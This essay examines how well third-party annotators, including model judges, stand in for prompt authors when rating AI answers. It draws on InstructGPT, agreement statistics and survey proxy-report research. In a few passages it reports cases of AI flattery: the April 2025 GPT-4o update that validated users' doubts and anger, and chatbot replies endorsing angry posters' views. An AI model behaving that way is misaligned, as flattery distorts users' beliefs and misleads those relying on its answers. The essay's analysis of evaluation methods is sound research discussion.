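# How well third-party annotators stand in for the people who wrote the prompts

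## Who judges AI answers and whose judgment is wanted

People who build AI systems commonly find out which answers are good by having someone read and rate them. Often the rater did not write the prompt and will never use the answer. The person who wrote the prompt to meet some need is the prompt author, or first party. A third-party annotator is any person or AI model that judges an answer to a prompt someone else wrote for their own purposes. Annotators are easy to hire and authors are usually hard to reach, so annotators' ratings are used in place of authors' opinions. This sometimes works well, but annotators can look very trustworthy even when it doesn't.

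*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Is coffee good for you?" as an example. Suppose the person asking has high blood pressure but didn't think to mention it. Answer A discusses antioxidants and mental alertness. Answer B is duller and is mostly about blood pressure and who should cut down. Two annotators read the prompt and both answers, and both pick A, which is a sensible choice for a general reader, but the person asking would have picked B. The annotators agree completely but are both wrong about what that person needed, and a third annotator would probably have picked A too.

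Prompts like this are common in the collections that researchers use to test chatbots. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five such collections and had a language model sort them, allowing more than one category per query. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective and 18% lacked information that an answer would need. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, needed more context for a good answer. When the researchers gave evaluators invented context, the ranking of certain pairs of models flipped. This is good evidence that verdicts depend on facts missing from the prompt, but it doesn't show which verdict the people who wrote the queries would have given, because nobody consulted them.

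### What the labels are for

A label is a recorded judgment, which can be a score, an accept or reject, or a choice between two answers. The simplest use of labels is to compare systems. Two systems answer the same prompts, annotators pick the better answer each time, and the system with more wins ranks higher. When annotators misread prompts, the damage to the ranking is limited if the errors hurt both systems equally, but it is greater if one system tends to write cheerful general-purpose answers. Annotators who don't know the prompt author's situation will keep choosing those answers even when the other system's answers suit the author better.

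Developers also use labels to train a reward model, a program that scores answers automatically. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This process builds the annotators' habits into the system, including any habit of misreading people.

The remaining use is to check model judges, language models that rate answers in place of human annotators. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early and influential check of this kind. They wrote 80 questions, recruited 58 people (mostly graduate students) to compare the answers, and asked GPT-4 to do the same. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. But the recruits had not written the questions, so the 85% measures GPT-4's agreement with other third parties.

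In the same paper's second dataset, the judges did write the prompts. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 matched those votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were counted. These figures are much more direct evidence of whether a model judge can predict what prompt authors think, though visitors don't always vote carefully.

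Language models now do a lot of the judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two language models rated 8,930 responses, and the researchers checked those ratings against clinically trained annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that when judging whether a response broke a written rule, a model agreed with six human annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. For a question like that, the prompt writer's private wishes may not matter much, and an outsider who knows the rule could be the right person to ask.

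### InstructGPT: contractors in place of customers

InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best-documented early case of outsiders standing in for users. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the arrangement in detail and acknowledge its weak point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. A test like this selects labelers who judge answers as the researchers do, so it brings them closer to the customers' judgment only to the extent that the researchers already shared it.

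At first, labelers wrote prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with worked examples, and some were based on use cases that people had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT model was running, OpenAI could collect prompts from customers who tried it on a web page called the Playground. The training set for the example answers that the model first learned to imitate had 11,295 prompts from labelers and 1,430 from customers. The training set for the reward model, the stage that relied most on labelers' preferences, had 6,623 from labelers and 26,584 from customers, so about 80% of its prompts came from customers.

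For each of those prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores to make this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two answers have the same score, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one, and as the difference grows, the labeler becomes more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the labeler's choice. The customer who wrote the prompt x enters the formula only through x, and most comparisons had only one labeler.

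Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, they instead asked labelers "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant helping with the task. The answer depends on the labeler's own preference, which can differ from the user's. Labelers also put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The user might have ranked these in yet another order.

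On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. A margin that wide would hold even if labelers had misread many of the prompts, as long as the misreadings didn't mostly favor InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues still warn that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts," and that what a user intended could differ from what a labeler understood from the text.

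The agreement figures don't measure how far labelers diverged from the people who wrote the prompts, because they only compare labelers with other labelers. Labelers who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. A reward model trained on some labelers' choices predicted other labelers' choices almost as well as those of the labelers it had learned from (69.6% against 72.4%). Labelers did mark 7.9% of test prompts as unclear in intent, but they could only flag prompts that looked unclear, and the coffee question doesn't. OpenAI also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, because they had to guess too much about how someone would use the text.

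Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of the paper to the question "Who are we aligning to?" and name several groups. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers also shaped the result by choosing which prompts to send, and they can want something their own users don't, such as more time spent on a platform. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

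### What has changed since

Companies now combine more kinds of judgment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on ideal answers that humans or existing models wrote, followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from various sources. In April 2025 the company added a signal from prompt authors themselves, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The resulting GPT-4o update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company blamed several changes acting together and thought that user feedback had likely amplified the problem. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that it seemed off.

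The person who wrote a prompt isn't always right about the answer. Giving it a thumbs-up shows that they liked it at that moment, which doesn't necessarily mean it served them well. An outside annotator can be wrong about either what the prompt's author thinks of an answer or whether the answer is good for them.

More recently, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use of their data, material from employees' use of internal models, and AI-generated text. Anthropic's system card for the same model, a document about its training and testing, has a section on crowd workers, so paid outsiders seem to have kept a role. Since InstructGPT, training has changed so that one run can combine judgments from prompt writers, hired annotators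 and models, which makes it harder to tell whose judgment a finished system reflects.

### Reliability, validity and the three grades of judge

Survey researchers use the term "proxy report" for an answer that one person gives about another, such as a wife reporting how many hours her husband works. An annotator who says which answer the user would prefer is also giving a proxy report. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), for instance, annotators read conversations with two systems and either chose the one that "the user" would find more satisfying or answered "About the same." Pairs of annotators gave the same response only 47.4% of the time.

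That figure measures reliability, which is how far annotators agree with each other, or with themselves on a second occasion. Validity is how far a label matches what it is meant to represent, in this case the prompt author's own judgment or intent. The two coffee annotators agreed perfectly, but their labels had no validity.

Agreement between annotators is only loosely tied to how often they match the prompt's author. Suppose two annotators each choose between two answers on 100 prompts, with no ties, and agree on 73, roughly the InstructGPT rate. On the 27 prompts where they disagree, exactly one of them matches the author. If both match the author on the other 73, their average match rate is 86.5%. If neither matches the author on any of those 73, it is 13.5%. Nobody expects a rate that low in practice, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out. Low agreement does put a ceiling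 on validity, because annotators who contradict each other can't all match the author.

Collecting more labels averages out random error, meaning disagreement with the prompt's author that favors no system, but it doesn't remove systematic error, which leans one way. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from web search, where some people type a query only to reach a particular website. If labelers don't realize this, they won't reward a search engine for returning that site, and hiring more labelers who make the same mistake gives the same wrong result with more confidence.

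Model judges can make ratings look more reliable than they are. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared judges on prompts adapted to a particular user's needs. The model judges agreed with each other 100% of the time, and the human judges 40%. The 100% is weak evidence of reliability because the sample was small and the researchers had picked it for high consensus. The humans' difficulty is more informative, because they had to judge on behalf of a user whose preferences they might not share.

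Search researchers have useful terms for how far a judge is from the author. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, distinguish gold judges, who created the search topic and are experts in the task, from silver judges, who are experts but did not create the topic, and bronze judges, who are neither. They found low agreement between the groups. Thomas and colleagues also reserve gold for the person who had the need, and they consider a real searcher judging results during an actual search even better than an assessor who made up a topic for a test. Applied to chatbots, the person with high blood pressure is the gold judge of the coffee answers, a cardiologist reading the same prompt is silver, and a crowd worker with no medical training is bronze. The cardiologist knows far more about coffee and blood pressure than the author but cannot tell from the prompt that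 blood pressure is the issue.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw percentages flatter everyone, since two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance. Suppose an author and an annotator each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

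| | Annotator accepts | Annotator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author accepts | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Author rejects | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The annotator and the author agree on 50 + 20 = 70 answers, so observed agreement is 70%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if the annotator still accepted 70% of answers, but independently of the author's judgment. Both would accept 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the time and both would reject 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of the time, for a total of 54%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

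Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when nearly every answer gets the same label. If the prompt's author and the annotator each accept 90 answers out of 100, and agree only as often as chance predicts, they both accept 81 and both reject 1. Their raw agreement is then 82%, but their kappa is zero.

Published agreement figures can change a lot depending on how ties are treated. Zheng and colleagues' human judges agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% without. Kappa also doesn't show whether an annotator is too lenient or too strict. The annotator in the table above is too lenient, accepting 20 answers that the author rejected and rejecting only 10 that the author accepted, but kappa would still be 0.35 if those two numbers were swapped.

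The formula works for any two judges. It measures reliability when both are annotators, and validity when one is an annotator and the other is the prompt's author. Most of the kappas quoted for AI evaluations measure reliability, including the 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA* and the 0.19 between annotators in the dialogue study. Measuring validity requires labels from prompt authors, who are often anonymous or can no longer be reached. A person deciding whether to trust a set of annotator labels therefore usually has to look at cases where both annotators and authors were asked, and work out from them under what conditions an outsider's label reflects the author's judgment.

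## Deciding what the annotator should report

Comparing an annotator's label with the prompt author's makes sense only if both people are answering the same question, and "which answer is better?" can mean at least five. An annotator might be reporting what the author was asking for, which answer the author would pick, how pleased the author was, whether the answer is true, or whether it does the author any good. In the case of the person with high blood pressure who asked whether coffee is good for them, the five look like this:

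| What the label means | Question about the coffee answers | Who is best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the person want general facts or advice for themselves? | The person who asked |
| Preference | Which of the two answers would they choose? | The person who asked |
| Satisfaction | Were they happy with the answer they got? | The person who asked, ideally after using it |
| Correctness | Are the statements about coffee and blood pressure true? | A cardiologist, or anyone with good sources |
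| Interests | Will they be better off if they follow the answer? | The person who asked and a cardiologist together |

Prompt writers are the best judges of their own intent because they often leave part of it out of the prompt. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings, apparently meaning the Spider-Man trilogy with Tom Holland, which the participant had listed among recent activities. A model without that information replied that it depends how long "they" are, which is correct but doesn't answer what the participant meant to ask.

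An annotator can know what someone is asking for without knowing which answer they would prefer. Another participant in the same study asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. Both answers proposed a schedule, and one put the main work around noon because the participant's profile listed that as their most productive time. The participant rated the other answer "much better" and gave no reason. An annotator who understood the request perfectly could easily have picked the noon schedule. Even with the participants' profile notes, GPT-5.2 predicted their clear preferences only 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the answer written without the notes would have scored 55.0%.

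Preference compares answers, whereas satisfaction concerns a single answer. If an airline's chatbot refuses a traveler a refund, the traveler may prefer the politer of two refusals and be unhappy with both. Only the traveler knows how unhappy. The timing of the question matters too, because someone who rates a recipe before cooking it is rating how it reads.

Correctness is different, since people often ask a question because they can't judge the answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on what annotators contribute to training on human feedback, gives medication dosage as a case that calls for annotators with relevant expertise. A patient can be happy with a clear, confident answer that gives the wrong dose. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also sometimes overlook factual errors when they vote.

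The author's interests are the hardest of the five to judge, because the author knows their own life and goals, while an expert may know far more about the consequences of following the advice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its model should behave, lists a user's long-term wellbeing separately from their immediate desires. It also allows reliance on the model that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. But if they have said that they want to become a better programmer, finished code can be correct, match the request and please them without making them any better at programming.

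### The argument for the author's judgment

Search researchers often treat the author's judgment as the standard by definition. In 2023 Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, judged search results for topics they had written themselves, and described themselves as "the right answers by definition" except when they made human errors. Applied to chatbots, the argument goes roughly as follows:

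1. A good answer is one that serves the person who asked.
2. Whether it serves them depends on their situation, goals and tastes.
3. They know these things better than any outsider does.
4. When they read an answer, they can tell how well it fits, and they report this accurately.
5. So an annotator's label should match the author's judgment.

Judging an answer by how well it serves the person who asked is fine for most everyday requests, but it leaves out everyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and wellbeing of other people. If someone wants help harassing a former partner, their approval is a poor measure of the answer's quality. Coyne also thinks a company has some claim to decide its own chatbot's tone, and that a representative sample of the public should have a say in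 how a chatbot handles political controversies.

Whether an answer serves someone usually depends on their circumstances, as with the presentation schedule, although the date of a treaty is the same whoever asks for it. Authors usually know their circumstances better than an annotator does. But the person asking about coffee might have high blood pressure and not know it, and a doctor with their test results would then understand their situation better than they do.

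The most doubtful claim is that prompt authors can tell how well an answer fits and report it accurately. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes revealed preferences, which a person's behavior shows, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel thinks that satisfying revealed preferences may be only "a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy." A vote between two chatbot answers is a revealed preference. It would count as an informed one only if the prompt's author judged consistently, noticed what matters in the answer, and was not swayed by flattery, and there is evidence against all three.

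### Authors disagree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested consistency directly. The researchers recruited people online, had each person's ChatGPT account write a profile of them, and collected queries from their chat histories. A model answered each query twice, once with notes about the person and once without. The researchers selected 15 pairs of answers per person in which the notes made a substantial difference, and participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better," with "about the same" in the middle.

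Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

These numbers are rough. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Some of the mismatches may come from people who switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The two answers in each pair came from the same model and differed mainly in how personal they were, which many people may not have firm views about. Participants would probably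 have been more consistent if one answer had been plainly wrong.

Still, 68% is low enough to limit how often even a perfect annotator could match an author's recorded choice. One explanation is that people often work out a preference when asked instead of recalling one they already have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar argument, describing preferences as constructed from a person's values, norms and reasons. On that view, a preference is useful evidence about what someone values, but a developer shouldn't treat it as the final target.

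But inconsistency doesn't give an outsider a better claim to be right. If an author wavers between two answers, it is usually sensible to conclude that the author finds them about equally good. To deal with this, the researchers trained and tested their own prediction model only on the "much better" choices, which gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls.

### Authors overlook things

Sakai and colleagues give the clearest evidence that authors make mistakes by their own standards. Seven researchers wrote 50 search topics based on things they wanted to know, such as chicken breast recipes or the side effects of the Pfizer vaccine. For each topic, the author judged about 207 web pages as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Two outsiders, a student and a professional labeler, judged the same pages after reading the author's short description of what they wanted.

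To find out why the outsiders accepted more pages than the authors did, the researchers took 218 pages that the author had marked "not relevant" but both outsiders had called relevant, at least one of them highly relevant. The pages came from the half of the topics on which authors and outsiders had seen the pages in the same order. When the authors looked at these pages again, they reversed 102 of their labels, or 46.8%. On many of the pages they now called highly relevant, they noted that they didn't know how they had missed them. A few other pages were borderline, such as one with chicken recipes that might or might not have used breast meat.

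The 102 reversals are almost half of the rechecked pages but only about 3% of the 3,537 pages that authors had rejected on those topics, and the rechecked pages were the most disputed ones. Authors also knew that the outsiders had accepted these pages, and they had about ten per topic to read instead of about 200, so they may have read more carefully or given the outsiders the benefit of the doubt. Authors varied a lot, with one standing by 13 of 15 rejections and another reversing all four. The researchers didn't recheck pages that authors had accepted and outsiders had rejected, so this result can't show whether authors were too generous.

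The outsiders' disagreement brought the authors' mistakes to light, but the study still relied on the authors to decide which labels were mistakes, and they stood by the other 116 rejections. This suggests that, where the author is available, annotators should flag labels for the author to reconsider rather than overrule the author.

A tired author can fix an oversight by looking again, but that may not help if the problem is hard to see without training. *What Users Cannot See* examines problems of this second kind. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice and had GPT-5.6 reply to each three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They scored how far each reply soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

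The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default ones. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. The researchers worry that a warm reply endorsing an angry person's version of events could make things worse.

They then asked 94 American adults without clinical training to read one post each and its three replies. By majority vote, these readers spotted 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both found. The readers noticed some differences between the replies, since they correctly guessed which role the model was playing 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. But they rated the replies about equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default.

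The main limitation is that the readers were themselves third-party annotators and hadn't written the posts, so the experiment doesn't show what the posters would have noticed. I suspect posters would do no better, because people easily mistake a reply that agrees with them for one that is right, but the study didn't test that. The clinically trained annotators were an imperfect standard, since their kappa with each other on endorsement was only 0.40. The researchers also didn't measure whether the endorsing replies harmed anyone.

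Endorsement can also be fair, as when someone's boss really did treat them badly. The poster was there and knows more about what happened than a clinician reading the post, so the poster may be better at judging whether a reply took the right side, though a clinician is better at noticing that it took one. Asking either of them "was this helpful?" would not separate these two judgments.

### Authors reward flattery

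The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering shows a risk of giving users' approval more weight. OpenAI says the update's changes, including a new signal from thumbs ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable answers.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial before release, OpenAI looked at users' thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used the model. OpenAI's standard tests also went well, but none of the tests it used for deployment decisions measured flattery. Expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI sided with the trial users, who liked the update, and later described this as "the wrong call."

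The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough, partly from user feedback, to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped expose it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

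This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. The company made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the account how much of the flattery came from thumbs ratings. Nor is it clear that the expert testers were a better standard, because their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs ratings from Claude users. At least in the short term, users tended to favorably rate conversations with "disempowerment potential," meaning roughly that the model might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. This doesn't prove that people prefer the harmful part, because the ratings covered whole conversations and the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a better reply.

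In both cases, the ratings may have been accurate reports of satisfaction. They mislead only if a developer reads them as reports of the users' interests.

### What the author still decides

Someone who defends the author's judgment can concede all of this and still trust the author about intent. Suppose someone with a cold asks which antibiotic to take. A doctor can say that antibiotics don't work on colds and that the person would be better off without them, but can't say that the person was really asking about something else. *Position* (2024), a paper on the goals of AI alignment, notes that people's intentions can be irrational or misinformed, but a misinformed intention is still the one the person had.

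I find this reply convincing, with one qualification. People sometimes write a prompt before they have quite decided what they want, so there may be no definite intent to report. A request can also have a goal beyond its literal wording. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who asks the model to edit code "so the tests don't fail." The model should assume that the user wants working code, not a trick that forces the tests to pass, unless the user has said that passing is all that matters. An annotator can make the same assumption and will usually be right, but only the user can confirm it. The retest doesn't undermine this either, since participants said which answer they preferred, not what they had meant by the prompt, and people can change their minds about the best answer without changing what they meant.

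The person who wrote the prompt also has a say in what serves their interests. A cardiologist can estimate how three cups of coffee a day will affect someone's blood pressure, but the person drinking the coffee decides whether the pleasure is worth the risk.

It's important to decide which of these judgments to collect before labeling starts. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," and Coyne points out that a labeler could read this as asking for company policy, their own opinion or the standards of the community. If labelers read it differently, they are answering different questions, which may be part of the reason annotators so often disagree. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, and choosing the annotators, instructions and checks to suit each one. For example, agreement between annotators is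 a reasonable check on a factual label, but if the aim is to learn what a varied group of people prefers, some disagreement is part of what the labels should record.

Before collecting labels, a project should write down the exact question each label will answer. Questions about what the prompt's author meant, preferred or felt should go to the author, or the project should treat the annotator's label as a guess about that person. Questions about whether something is true should go to someone who can check. Questions about whether the author will be better off should go to someone who understands the consequences, and the author should say how much each consequence matters. A project that needs more than one of these kinds of answer should ask for them separately.

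## How accurately people report facts and behaviour for others

An annotator's label is often a guess about another person, and survey researchers have decades of experience with such guesses. In many household surveys, one person, the proxy, answers for everyone who lives there. Triplett (2010), in *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, gives three reasons for allowing this: some people are too young, old or ill to answer for themselves; interviewing one person is cheaper and quicker than tracking down a whole household; and the proxy sometimes knows more, for example because they keep the family checkbook.

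### Checking a proxy's answer

A researcher can compare a proxy's answer with the person's own, or compare both with an independent record such as a tax form. The first method is easier because good records are hard to get, but it can't show who is wrong when the two answers differ.

Triplett encountered this problem in a 2008 US survey of arts participation, which covered 18,444 adults, 5,926 of whom had a spouse or partner answer for them. With all reports included, 54.3% of adults had read a book in the past year and 8.3% had read poetry. Without the partners' reports, the figures were 55.6% and 9.1%. The gap between self-reports and partners' reports is wider than this, because most of the full sample was self-reports. If partners' reports counted for 32% of the estimate, as they did of the sample, then partners reported that about 51.5% of the people they described had read a book and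 6.6% had read poetry. For going to the movies, a more visible activity, leaving out the partners' reports made no difference.

Husbands and wives may not notice each other's reading, or people may exaggerate how much they read. It may also be that people with partners actually read less than single people, who have no partner to answer for them. Comparisons of this kind often have this last problem, because people who have proxies differ from people who don't.

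Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, show that gaps between proxy reports and self-reports can come partly from differences between the people described. In a survey of people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, proxies reported difficulty managing money for 55% of the people they described, compared with 7% of self-reporters, a ratio of 8.2. But dementia was also more common in the proxy group (19% against 6%). When the researchers paired people with similar ages, incomes, education and medical histories, the ratio fell to 3.8. For difficulty seeing, it fell to 1.01, almost no difference. Real differences that the matching missed may explain some of the remaining gap for managing money.

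*Does who responds matter?* (Beuoy and Goddard, 2025) found that the odds of a survey classifying someone as disabled were 4.5 times higher when a proxy answered, after adjusting for age, education, health and other characteristics. But the survey accepted proxies only for people who were physically or mentally unable to respond, so even perfectly accurate proxies would have reported more disability. Beuoy and Goddard say their design can't show that proxies caused the gap.

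A change in who answers a survey can also look like a change in the population. The US National Health Interview Survey stopped taking proxy reports of height and weight in 1997, and average body mass index rose more than expected that year. Reither and Utz suggest that the sharp rise may not have been real.

### Checks against records

In *Proxy Reports*, which dates from 1990, Moore (2010) checked a US Census Bureau survey against government payment records. Interviewers visited households every four months and asked which benefits each adult had received in each of the past four months. Proxies gave about a third of the interviews. Moore compared two rounds of answers from 1983 and 1984 with the records of eight benefit programs, covering four states for the federal programs and three for the state-run ones. The table shows how often first-round answers omitted a benefit for a month in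 which the person had received it.

| Program | Self-reporters missed | Proxies missed | Recipients (self / proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Families with Dependent Children (state) | 46.8% | 77.3% | 94 / 22 |
| Workers' compensation (state) | 44.5% | 73.3% | 32 / 15 |
| Unemployment insurance (state) | 41.3% | 54.5% | 151 / 68 |
| Food stamps (state) | 25.3% | 36.1% | 184 / 36 |
| Supplemental Security Income (federal) | 26.1% | 24.1% | 90 / 29 |
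| Veterans' benefits (federal) | 17.8% | 17.3% | 107 / 42 |
| Civil service pensions (federal) | 15.9% | 16.7% | 63 / 6 |
| Social Security (federal) | 5.6% | 9.9% | 1,230 / 238 |

Moore concludes that self-reporters had only a small and inconsistent advantage over proxies, and that the striking result is how much both groups missed. It is hard to dispute that both missed a lot, but the claim of a small, inconsistent advantage fits the federal programs better than the state ones, where proxies missed more in both rounds, by 8 to 31 percentage points. But those state comparisons rest on only 12 to 74 people with proxies, and only Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare program, had a statistically significant gap in both rounds.

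Overall error rates would have been misleading here. On that welfare program, self-reporters gave a wrong answer for 1.2% of months and proxies for only 0.9%, even though proxies missed far more of the payments. Most people received no payments, which is easy to report correctly. About 2.7% of the self-reporters were recipients, compared with 1.3% of the people with proxies, so self-reporters had more chances to make the common mistake of missing a payment.

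Moore also checked whether proxies did especially badly on months further back, or in large households where they had more people to report on. Neither factor made a consistent difference. Moore tentatively suggests that hardly anyone searches their memory in such interviews, and that self-reporters and proxies both make quick estimates from scraps of knowledge and rules of thumb. Self-reporters would then make little use of their better memory.

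Berk, Horgan and Meyers (1986) checked responses to a national household survey against information from medical providers. Proxies and people reporting on themselves made about the same amount of error on mental illness, but proxies appeared to be more accurate on physical conditions that carry a stigma. A likely reason is that proxies have less cause for embarrassment.

Accuracy also depends on the proxy's relationship to the person. In *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?*, Tamborini and Kim (2013) checked survey earnings against tax records. Proxy reports added no substantial bias for married people, but they understated single women's earnings. Married couples often manage money together, so a spouse is more likely to know the figure than a single person's proxy. Tamborini and Kim had also predicted that proxies would understate women's earnings in particular,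 perhaps because people undervalue women's paid work.

Proxies can be right on average and still describe individuals poorly. Bickart, Phillips and colleagues found this in an experiment with 90 couples, reported in *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*. Each partner spent 20 minutes alone at a computer looking through vacation options, and the software logged what they opened. The couples then planned a trip together, and each person said how many options they and their partner had each looked at. When asked for an estimate, people said their partners had looked at 28.7 options on average, close to the true average of 27.7. When asked for a count, they said 22.4 on average, against a true 26.5.

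Across all the couples, though, the correlation between reported and actual behavior was 0.64 for self-reports and 0.34 for reports about partners. Squaring these figures shows that self-reports accounted for about 41% of the differences in behavior between people, and partners' reports for about 12%. Partners' reports would be good enough to estimate how much people browse on average, but not to identify who browses a lot.

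### How a proxy arrives at an answer

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman how many cups of coffee her husband drank last week. She can count the cups she saw him drink and any he mentioned having at work. If that isn't enough, she can reason that he generally drinks a lot of coffee, or start from how much she drinks herself and adjust.

People can usually report someone else's behaviour better when they have seen it. Schwarz and Wellens (1994), in *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, cite a survey of 200 Illinois couples that compared each person's own answers with their partner's answers about them. For activities that couples often did together, the correlations averaged 0.62 in telephone interviews and 0.78 face to face. For activities they did together less often, the averages were 0.48 by telephone and 0.29 face to face. These figures measure agreement, so they could include mistakes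 that both partners made. Bickart and colleagues tested accuracy in a second experiment, in which 40 pairs of student roommates kept diaries for a week. Roommates who had seen more of each other's behaviour did not report it more accurately.

In the Illinois survey, proxy reports and self-reports agreed somewhat more on topics that couples discussed often. Menon, Bickart and colleagues (1995), in *How Well Do You Know Your Partner?*, found that with more discussion, proxies recalled more specific episodes and reached their answers more as self-reporters do. In the vacation experiment, 29% of people used something from the conversation when reporting on their partner, but only 7% recalled a specific activity that their partner had looked at, compared with 32% when reporting on themselves. Couples who talked for longer reported more browsing by their partners, but their individual reports were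 not significantly more accurate.

When proxies can't answer from what they have seen or heard, they rely on their picture of the person. Schwarz and Wellens expected this because people tend to explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character. Several of the seven experiments they report from Germany support the idea. In one, shoppers rated how much they or their spouse liked the main political parties. Liking for the conservative Christian Democrats had almost no correlation with liking for the center-left Social Democrats in self-reports (−0.07), but the correlation was −0.57 in reports about spouses, as if people had decided that their spouse was left-wing or right-wing and inferred the ratings from that.

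Most of the shoppers were women, so part of this difference might be between wives' and husbands' politics. But when 20 couples reported on both themselves and each other, proxy answers to related questions were again more consistent with each other than self-reports were on six of eight topics. Proxies also underestimate how much a person's behaviour varies from day to day. The correlation between a person's usual television viewing and their viewing the day before was 0.52 in self-reports and 0.83 in proxy reports. Proxies seem to assume that yesterday was a normal day, while the people themselves remember when it wasn't. Schwarz and Wellens warn that consistent answers from a proxy are therefore not a sign of accuracy.

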